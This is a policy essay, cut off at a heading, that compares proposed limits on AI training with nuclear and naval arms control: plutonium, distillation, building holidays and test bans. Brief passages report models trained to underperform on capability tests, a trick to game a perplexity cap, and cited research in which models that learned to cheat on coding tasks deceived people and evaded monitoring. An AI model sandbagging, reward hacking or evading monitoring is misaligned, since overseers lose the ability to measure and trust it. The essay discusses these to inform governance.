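Some advocates of nuclear power think that plutonium from power stations is a poor bomb material and that the worry about it is exaggerated. Fuel that stays in a reactor for years builds up plutonium-240 as well as plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 gives off stray neutrons, which can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and make the explosion smaller and less predictable. Under the grades used today, weapons-grade plutonium is less than 7 percent plutonium-240 and reactor-grade is at least 19 percent, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

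In 1962, the US tested a nuclear device that used reactor-grade plutonium. DOE's *Additional information concerning underground nuclear weapon test of reactor grade plutonium* describes the test as successful and gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons. The government declassified the result in July 1977, three months after Carter's decision on reprocessing.

The 1962 US test is weaker evidence than it first appears. *US 1962 nuclear weapons test of reactor grade Plutonium* (Jones, 2013) points out that any plutonium with more than 7 percent plutonium-240 then counted as reactor-grade, and that the US has never revealed the exact share in the device. *Proving a Negative*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that the plutonium cannot have resembled what comes out of a modern power station, because the fuel had spent far too little time in the reactor.

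The blog may be right about the test, but this does not make power-station plutonium safe. Some people have urged the IAEA to relax its safeguards on reactor-grade plutonium. According to Jones, its staff consulted states with nuclear weapons and did not think the change would be prudent. Those states know the most about bomb design, so their advice is better evidence than a single test with undisclosed material. A power station's operator can also get weapons-grade plutonium by removing fuel after a few months, when it contains little plutonium-240. Doing so wastes fuel and reduces electricity output, and inspectors would probably notice such an unusual shutdown.

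### How developers turn answers into training data

Reinforcement learning already turns a model's output into training data. The model writes answers, and the developer grades them and trains on the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, suggests that companies might also produce pretraining data this way, because they are running short of high-quality human writing. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether a proof or a program is correct. Nobody can check an essay this way, but a developer can have a model write many essays, revise each one several times, and rate them for originality and errors. The developer then keeps only the best, because without this selection a model would only learn to imitate itself.

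AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, showed in 2017 how much a program can improve by training repeatedly on its own output. Its neural network estimated which moves were good in a given position and who would win. The program played 25,000 games against itself, and before each move it searched through possible continuations, running the network thousands of times. The network and the search together played better than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search and the results of the games, and the network's better estimates improved the next round of search. Each round of inference produced the data for the next round of training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises the possibility that the same cycle could rapidly improve language models, though answers to most questions that people ask a chatbot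 can't be scored as clearly as a game of Go.

Inference for customers can yield the same kind of data, and customers do some of the grading for free. When a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, the programmer's tests show whether the fix worked. When a user rephrases a question, the first answer was probably poor.

The amounts are large. The service described earlier, with a million users who each ask for ten replies of 500 tokens a day, produces five billion tokens a day from a model with a billion weights. In four days its output matches the 20 billion tokens of text used to pretrain the model. A grading model of the same size would need about

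2 × 1 billion weights × 5 billion tokens = 10¹⁹ FLOP

to read one day's replies. A single H100 chip running at half its capacity can do that in under three hours. If the company keeps the best 1 percent, it gains 50 million tokens a day, or roughly 200 megabytes of text, which would fit on any memory stick. With a larger model and a grader to match, grading costs more, but no more than writing the replies did.

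### Distillation by outsiders

The customer also receives the answers and can train on them. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model, usually a smaller one, on the output of a powerful "teacher" model. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and put together 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion weights on these examples.

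This took very little computation. If each example was 2,000 tokens long, one pass through all of them would take

6 × 72 billion weights × 21.5 million tokens = 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or about a thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report. Even with five billion tokens of teacher output, the same student would need only 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A cap on the size of training runs would therefore miss a good deal of distillation. The expensive work happened earlier, when OpenAI trained the teacher, and a distiller gets part of the benefit for the price of the answers.

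Reuters notes, however, that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and that developers still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic said three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Just Security recounts. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleges that since late 2024 they have extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.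 The companies allegedly reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but consider it the core of these companies' strategy.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral, common practice that American companies also use. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry claimed that some American companies had disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models, and it promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private talks in Chengdu in July. Reuters reported that they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual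 property, without committing to anything specific. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

It is uncertain how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the companies' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The advisory does not resolve this uncertainty. Billions of tokens are a tiny amount compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, although a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal in post-training. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models did not come out until August and September 2025.

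If the US and China both capped training, the country with weaker models could still partly catch up by distilling the stronger ones, as long as the other country kept offering them. AI Futures Project sees an advantage for the US in this, because if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil.

### Proposed rules against training on served outputs

Anyone who wants to limit training but not serving has to decide how to count serving that produces training data. Dean and Larsen put it in a separate category. In their example of what a company might disclose, 64 percent of its computing goes to capabilities research and 21 percent to serving customers. Of those 21 percentage points, 2 are labeled "trained on", meaning that the company trains on the output or a paraphrase of it, or does something similar. Adding these 2 points to the research brings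 the share that advances capabilities to 66 percent. To allow this calculation, the company would log whether the output of each batch of inference feeds into training.

AI Futures Project would instead forbid the practice. Under its proposed minimum requirements for inference that serves outside customers, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from others, and not to train on customers' data or anything else they retain from serving those customers. Auditors with about as much access as a trusted employee would check both promises. If the penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough.

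These rules resemble the nuclear approach, in which an operator may run a reactor but may not separate the plutonium or buy any from abroad. They have a gap, because customers post a great deal of AI-written text on the public web, and a company that collects web pages for pretraining will pick up some of its own models' answers without buying them or keeping logs. An auditor could hardly require the company to filter out all such text, since nobody can identify it reliably. But web pages rarely show which answers worked, so this text is less valuable for training than a log that records that.

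The rules would also have a drawback. A developer can see where its model fails in customers' conversations, but under a strict ban it could not train on those conversations, even to correct a dangerous fault. The developer would have to write its own new examples of the fault instead.

### Where data differ from plutonium

Training data should be easier to control than plutonium in one respect. A reactor running on uranium fuel always makes plutonium, but a company can serve a model without keeping its answers. Some business customers already have contracts under which the AI company stores nothing from their conversations. A government could require this for all customers. AI companies would then have no stored answers to grade, but they would also lose records that help them detect misuse.

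The customers would still have their copies of the answers. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power station at Bushehr on the condition that Iran returns it once it is spent, so the plutonium does not stay in Iran. An AI company cannot take back its answers, so it can only choose its customers, and the transfer stations show how hard that is.

A supplier can also try to make the by-product less useful. The Science Council's *Bombs reprocessing and reactor grade plutonium* defends a reprocessing plan that the US announced in 2006, under which the plutonium would always stay mixed with other elements and be useless for weapons without further processing. Similarly, NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data. The mixed plutonium would still have worked as reactor fuel, but a customer whom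 an AI company wrongly suspects gets a worse answer and may never know.

The biggest difference is that the forbidden step is easier to detect with plutonium than with training data. A reprocessing plant needs thick shielding and remote handling, and it releases radioactive gases when it dissolves the fuel. Inspectors know roughly what to look for and can watch the few existing plants. Grading a day's output from the small service took one chip less than three hours, and the grading program may look much like one that checks for misuse or measures customer satisfaction. Training on the graded output is easier to notice than the grading, but as the Qwen example shows, the training run may be small.

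Bookkeeping works for plutonium because an operator who removes half a kilogram has half a kilogram less. A company that copies its logs into a training set still has the logs, so an inventory would show nothing missing. An auditor would instead have to examine the training sets and trace where each part came from. Paraphrasing makes that harder, which is presumably why Dean and Larsen include it in their definition.

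AI Futures Project warns that if governments temporarily halted frontier training and required companies to use all their computing to serve customers, companies might rush to generate and stockpile data beforehand. They could also keep the answers they served during the halt. Spent fuel similarly piles up while a state is not reprocessing, and a state that later builds a reprocessing plant can draw on decades of it. Unless the rules required companies to delete their logs as they went, a long halt could end with a burst of training on everything they had saved.

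## Building holidays and limits on ship size in the naval treaties

A halt to AI training could be temporary, and existing models could stay in service while it lasted. A similar naval measure was the *building holiday*, in which governments agreed not to begin new ships of a certain class for a fixed period but kept the ships they had. Five powers agreed to one for their largest warships in 1922 and later extended it to the end of 1936. They also limited the size of each ship, which is a precedent for limiting how capable an AI model may be.

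### The Washington treaty of 1922

The Washington treaty, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, put three limits on capital ships. It defined capital ships as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns with a calibre of more than 8 inches.

One limit was on each country's total tonnage. The table shows how many ships of the largest permitted size would fit into each total, and how many capital ships each country kept at first, after some early scrapping and replacement.

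| Country | Total tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons that would fit | Capital ships kept at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 18 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 15 | 20 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 10 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 10 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 10 |

The building holiday also barred countries from beginning new capital ships until 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. Britain could still build two, and France and Italy, whose ships were older and smaller, could begin replacements in 1927 and 1929.

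The treaty also set a *qualitative limit*, a cap on how powerful each weapon may be rather than how many there are. A new capital ship could not displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain kept the 41,200-ton Hood because it already existed.

Under limits on total tonnage alone, a navy could have scrapped its oldest ships and built better ones of the same weight, and its rivals would have felt obliged to follow. The building holiday prevented this for ten years. After that, a ship normally had to be 20 years old before a new one could replace it, and the cap on ship size would keep each generation from being larger than the last.

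Navies could modernise old ships during the holiday only to protect them against aircraft and submarines. They could add deck armour, or bulges along the hull to absorb torpedo explosions, if this added no more than 3,000 tons per ship. That was less than a tenth of the weight of most American battleships. They could not change the side armour or the main guns, with a few exceptions, mainly for France and Italy.

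Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 in return for a ban on new fortifications on many Pacific islands, including American ones. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, quotes naval leaders in Tokyo advising their delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, that a fiercer building race would follow if the talks failed, and that Japan could not match the US in numbers.

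### Cruisers and the London treaties

The American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, said the treaty "absolutely ends" the race in naval armaments. But it left the number of smaller warships unlimited, capping them only at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies began building cruisers up to that cap. Costlow cites Stephen Roskill's conclusion that the conference had ensured a substantial increase in the size and armament of cruisers, and Sadao Asada's finding that Japan took the lead in designing heavy cruisers, which its navy intended as substitutes for battleships.

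Governments took eight years to close this gap. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in April 1930, extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936 and removed nine more capital ships from service, which left the US, Britain and Japan with 15, 15 and 9. It also limited these three countries' cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The US could have 18 heavy cruisers totaling 180,000 tons, an average of exactly 10,000 tons each, so the negotiators evidently expected the US to build every ship up to the cap.

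Japan got 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, about 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. Across these classes, its share was almost exactly the 70 percent it had failed to get for capital ships. France and Italy stayed outside this part of the treaty, so it included an "escalator clause". If building by an outside country threatened one of the three countries bound by the limits, that country could exceed them after telling the other two, which could then expand in proportion.

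The 1930 treaty also had a rule on use, which normally barred a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before getting everyone aboard to safety. This rule had no expiry date, while the new limits on building expired at the end of 1936. Like other rules on submarine warfare, the rule collapsed in wartime.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice it needed to end the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it left a new conference in London. The US, Britain and France went on without it. Their *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* of March 1936 set no national totals. It kept the cap of 35,000 tons for battleships and lowered the maximum gun size to 14 inches. The signers agreed not to begin any heavy cruisers, light cruisers above 8,000 tons or battleships below 17,500 tons until 1943. This ruled out cruisers and battleships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, so that no signer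 could build a ship slightly stronger than everyone else's cruisers and start a new race in that class.

Countries also had to describe each ship to the others at least four months before they began building it. If a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke the size limits, any signatory could depart from those limits after three months of consultation. The 14-inch limit on guns would return to 16 inches unless Japan and Italy agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused five days before the deadline.

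Britain had already committed itself by then. Its first two new battleships, the King George V and the Prince of Wales, had 14-inch guns because of the treaty, according to Navy General Board, a naval history site. A country that complies early with a qualitative limit can be left with weaker weapons if others refuse.

### Whether the treaties worked

The holiday itself held, and for 15 years the great powers built almost no capital ships, although each could have built more. Historians disagree about how much of this the treaties caused and whether it was a good thing.

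Costlow, an analyst at an American defence think tank, argues that the naval treaties mostly confirmed decisions governments had already made. In 1919 Britain told its armed forces to assume in their planning that there would be no great war for ten years, and severe cuts to the navy followed. The US Congress wanted to balance its budget. Japan's naval budget had grown nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, and Katō thought the country could not afford its planned fleet. On this account, naval spending would have fallen in the 1920s even without the treaties.

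Costlow also argues that the treaties did harm later. Congress hesitated to pay even for ships that the limits allowed, because it expected the next treaty to require scrapping them. The historian John Maurer argues that Britain and the US made a serious strategic blunder in the 1930s by trying to prolong the system instead of rearming. Japanese planners in 1941 knew that the American navy would soon overtake theirs, which gave them a reason to attack early.

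These two criticisms are in tension. If the treaties only recorded what governments would have done anyway, they cannot also have left the US with too few ships in 1941. Costlow can reconcile them by saying that budgets restrained building in the 1920s and the expectation of further treaties restrained it in the 1930s, but then the treaties did have a large effect of their own.

Other historians are more favourable. Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy* argues that the conference replaced the diplomatic system that the First World War had destroyed. Nakatani credits Katō with suppressing opposition in the Japanese navy, and finds that the dissenters did not begin to challenge the treaty until 1930. Asada, though not an admirer of the treaty, writes that it left neither the Japanese nor the American navy able to conduct offensive operations against the other.

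The evidence suggests that the treaties stopped an expensive race in battleships while all the main powers preferred to stop, and moved part of it to cruisers. They did not keep Japan's government from changing its mind, and they gave the other powers no good way to respond when it did.

### A pause on training as a building holiday

AI Futures Project offers four options for slowing AI in the US, and the first is close to a building holiday. The government would temporarily forbid companies to improve their most capable models, including those they use only internally. It could enforce this by requiring companies to use their computing power only to run inference for outside customers, and to leave any excess idle. AI Futures Project regards this as a stopgap that the government could impose with little preparation while setting up more flexible rules.

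A building holiday makes sense only if the existing weapons are tolerable. Scher and colleagues, who want a much longer halt, make this point about AI. They argue that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

A building holiday also preserves the leader's advantage. Pakistan opposes a ban on producing fissile material for this reason, but Japan accepted a fixed gap in naval strength because it expected the gap to widen in an open race. China's view of a mutual pause may likewise depend on how it expects to fare without one. It would have reason to agree if it expects a chip shortage to hold it back, but reason to refuse if it expects to catch up.

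AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US paused alone. The current gap is four to eight months, but catching up would take longer because Chinese companies would lose the American models and algorithms they learn from. The US could resume if Chinese dominance became imminent, which amounts to an escalator clause.

An escalator clause depends on the other navies having time to respond, and battleships were slow to build. The Washington treaty let a navy begin a replacement 17 years after completing the old ship and put the new one into service after 20, which implies about three years of construction. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934, and the limits ended two years later. A battleship begun then would have been ready around the start of 1940, so Japan's rivals had about five years' warning.

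A pause on training would give far less. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips took about four months to pretrain a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with 100,000 such chips serving customers during a pause could switch them to training and finish the same run in 12 days, if they worked together just as efficiently. The four months' notice required before construction under the 1936 rule was about a ninth of the time a battleship took to build, but it would be ten times as long as this training run.

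Companies might also have a backlog to work through when a pause ends. In January 1936, nearly a year before the holiday ended, Britain approved a schedule for ten new battleships, but it still had to build them one by one. AI researchers could use a pause to find better training methods and then apply them all at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) call unused progress of this kind an "overhang" and note that someone might also leak or steal it. An international pause would add a stock of unused chips, which AI Futures Project compares to dry tinder.

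Visibility is another difference. A battleship stands in a shipyard for years, so the Washington treaty could do without inspectors and only require governments to report each new ship's start date and planned size. Outsiders could see that a ship existed more easily than they could check its weight. According to Navy General Board, nobody had solid evidence to support allegations of cheating, which was one reason for the escalator clause.

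A training run needs no new equivalent of a shipyard, because it can take place in a data centre that was serving customers the day before. Even outsiders invited into a company find its progress hard to describe to others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the assessors extensive access but, to avoid helping competitors, removed from the published version most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even to the assessors. A foreign government deciding whether to invoke an escalator clause would have less evidence than they did.

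### Post-training as modernisation

Training an old model further resembles modernising an old ship, except that the improvement can be much larger. Kaplan compares models' pretraining loss, their error at predicting text, with Anthropic's own index of capability after all training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
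|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so the 22-point rise from GPT-4o to o3 came mainly from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was the better pretrained model, but o3 scored well above it, much as a refitted old ship might outperform a new one. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A holiday that covered only pretraining would therefore leave a large source of capability gains unrestricted.

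MIRI's draft treaty limits the compute for post-training to a tenth of its cap for a whole training run. The Washington Treaty's allowance for modernising a ship was similar, at 3,000 tons, or about a twelfth of the 35,000-ton limit. But the naval negotiators could also forbid changes to particular parts of a ship, because an inspector can tell a torpedo bulge from a bigger gun. Post-training changes the same weights whether it makes a model safer or better at research.

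AI Futures Project's complete pause avoids this difficulty by leaving no computing power for post-training. It would also prevent companies from training a model to correct a dangerous fault. AI Futures Project would like to reserve some computing power for safety research during a pause, but expects this to complicate enforcement.

### Measuring capability for a cap

The naval treaties limited the tonnage of ships and the calibre of their guns, but not fighting power itself. To measure tonnage, the five powers had to agree on a definition, and they chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Ships built under the same treaty could still be unequal. Asada judged Japan's heavy cruisers faster and more heavily gunned than their American counterparts.

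The closest AI equivalent of tonnage is training FLOP. Both can be counted, and better designs get more capability from the same amount of either. A cap on a model's capability would be more ambitious, like a cap on a ship's fighting power.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests a measure between the two. A model's loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next. Its *perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so under a limit, developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity.

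Larsen and colleagues point out that a company could cheat by training a very capable model never to use the letter Z. Whenever a Z came next in the test text, p would be zero and the loss infinite, so the model would appear incapable and pass. Auditors would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones, and a company could have honest reasons for some changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens.

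Companies also measure loss on different texts, usually their own code, so their figures are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily fix this with a shared test set, which would give companies a common measure of loss, much as standard displacement gave navies a common measure of ship size.

The limit would have to take effect quickly to matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since. The difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 represents 15 months of progress at the old rate and about two months at the new one.

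A cap on loss could also move the competition elsewhere, as the cap on battleships did. Kaplan worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap on perplexity, because developers could add limits on post-training later. The naval powers added limits on cruisers after eight years, but such a delay would be far too long for AI.

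AI Futures Project would measure finished models instead, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could say whether it exceeded a treaty cap of 155. A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by briefly training the model on the tested skills to see whether hidden ability appeared, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to do badly.

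*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper objection that a point on an AI index, unlike a degree Celsius, does not stand for the same amount everywhere on the scale, and that no existing measure of capability has units that do. This is a serious problem for regulating the speed of progress. The best score on Epoch's index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, while METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete began to rise only 40 percent faster, in October of that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

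A cap needs less than this, because inspectors only have to know whether a model is above or below the limit. But they may disagree even about that when one model is better at programming and another at biology. Battleships also had different strengths, but the naval treaties could limit their size using a single measure, displacement.

The AI Futures Project's third option restricts models by age, which largely avoids the need for measurement. Companies could train models of any capability, but could use a model for AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. A company that completed a better model every three months would then have to do its research with one three generations old. This limits use for only one purpose, and it allows more capable models as each one becomes old enough. It would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research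 most, and outside customers would probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them.

Inspectors would find a date easier to check than a capability score, but they would still have to decide which of a model's tasks count as AI research. The rule would also have to restart the waiting period after any further post-training. Otherwise a company could give a nine-month-old model the kind of training that separated o3 from GPT-4o and use it for AI research the same day.

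## Bans on weapons tests

The naval treaties forbade navies to build new warships. With nuclear weapons, governments have instead tried forbidding the explosions that show whether a design works. A test ban does not limit how many warheads a state may build from a proven design, but the state takes a risk if it relies on a new design that it has never exploded. The risk is small for the simplest bombs, and the US dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design. Later weapons were harder to get right. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who called testing "intimately intertwined with the design of nuclear weapon systems".

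### Explosions and earthquakes

Public pressure for a ban began with worries about fallout. In 1954 an American test called Bravo contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban.

Tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect, but underground tests were difficult. A deep enough explosion releases no radioactive debris, so the only signal is a tremor, which can look like an earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could identify 90 percent of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) New American data soon suggested that the threshold was closer to 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that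 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. According to Richards and Zavales, the actual number turned out to be about zero.

Another American worry was *decoupling*, in which a state muffles a test by exploding the bomb inside a large cavity. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory, but the effect was smaller. Soviet negotiators asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

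### Three inspections or seven

Because instruments could not always show whether a tremor came from a nuclear test, the US and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three inspections a year. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, reminded him that they had reduced their demand from about 20 a year to seven.

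By then, American research had cut the estimate of unidentified Soviet tremors above the proposed threshold to between 10 and 15 a year. Suppose there were 12, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would find the test 25 percent of the time, and seven would find it 58 percent of the time. If three of the 12 were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 62 percent with three inspections and 95 percent with seven. In practice, inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Even three inspections would have made a series of secret tests risky, and seven would have made it much riskier.

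No seismologist could say which of these risks was acceptable. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. Macmillan thought the two sides might settle on about five. In his letter to Kennedy, in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he complained of a "deadlock based upon the question of number".

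The two sides disagreed on the number of inspections and had not settled how inspectors would work, and the US Senate might have rejected a full ban anyway. They had also misunderstood each other about the number. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the American negotiator Arthur Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten inspections in an informal conversation without an interpreter, but the Soviets said they had understood two to four. Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American offer. He also suspected that inspectors would be spies, and Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, quote his later explanation that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In July 1963 he withdrew his offer of two or three inspections.

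The negotiators then dropped underground tests from the treaty, which removed the need for inspections, and finished within two weeks. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also bans them anywhere else if radioactive debris spreads beyond the state's own territory. The official text, published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1964), covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests. Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains that a peaceful explosion would have been hard to tell from a weapons test. The treaty therefore has no exception for peaceful purposes, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention.

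The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. It did little to slow weapons development. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it on condition that an extensive programme of underground tests continued. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week.

The limit reflected what instruments could detect in 1963, and it stayed the same long after they had improved. Richards and Zavales write that by the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the US had wanted in 1963. But governments did not finish negotiating a full ban until 1996.

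A limit on AI that covered only the training runs inspectors could easily see might push developers toward smaller runs or post-training, just as the partial test ban of 1963 pushed weapons tests underground. That ban was still worth having because the tests it prohibited were the ones that spread fallout. A large training run has no comparable side effect, so the only justification for a partial ban on training would be how much it slowed new models.

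### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 the US and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb and a hundredth of Bravo. It did not limit the number of tests. Both countries said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but the treaty did not come into force until 11 December 1990. In the meantime, arguments over Soviet cheating held it up in the US Senate, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts.

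The arguments were hard to resolve because seismologists do not measure yield, the energy of an explosion, directly. They measure the magnitude of the tremor and work back to the yield. Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites, where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀ Y

East Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

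The formulas differ because the rock at each site transmits the energy differently. A legal test of 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of 6.08 by the Soviet formula. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had tested at about three times the limit.

The two governments solved the problem by measuring some explosions at the test sites. After joint experiments, they agreed in June 1990 on new protocols that provided for on-site inspections and for measuring the shock wave close to the explosion. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty was also the first under which they agreed to share data about their test programmes.

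### The comprehensive ban in 2026

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions of any size, for any purpose. The Conference on Disarmament failed to reach consensus on the treaty, as it later failed to do on fissile material. Supporters therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to a Russian Foreign Ministry statement in Sputnik's *俄外交部：因美国等一些国家立场，《全面禁止核试验条约》生效前景不明* (2026).

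The treaty is not in force because every state on a list of those that had nuclear reactors when it was negotiated must ratify it. The encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* names nine whose ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the US have signed the treaty, but India, North Korea and Pakistan have not. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The Russian ministry mainly blames the US for the delay, although Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023.

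Governments have largely behaved as if the treaty were in force. The last confirmed nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017. This restraint became less certain in late 2025, when President Trump ordered the US to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), later statements from his government left it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Russia also threatened to resume testing. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which both deny.

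Decoupling is still a worry. On 30 September 2026 the American nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled test, the kind that China is allegedly conducting in secret.

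### Whether a training run is a test or production

A training run resembles a weapons test because it shows whether a design works. Developers cannot be sure how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and a promising combination of data and algorithms may perform worse than expected at full size.

Training an AI model resembles production because a successful run also yields a usable model. A nuclear test destroys the device, so designers who learn that it works must still make the material for every warhead. After a successful training run, an AI developer already has the weights and can copy them for almost nothing.

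A ban on large training runs would therefore restrict more than a test ban does, because a model does not exist until someone trains it. A state can build a warhead without testing it, as the US did in 1945.

After training a model, the developer runs it on sample tasks purely to find out what it can do. This testing is inference, and banning it would be perverse because governments and developers would then know less about the models they already have.

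### Kilotons and FLOP

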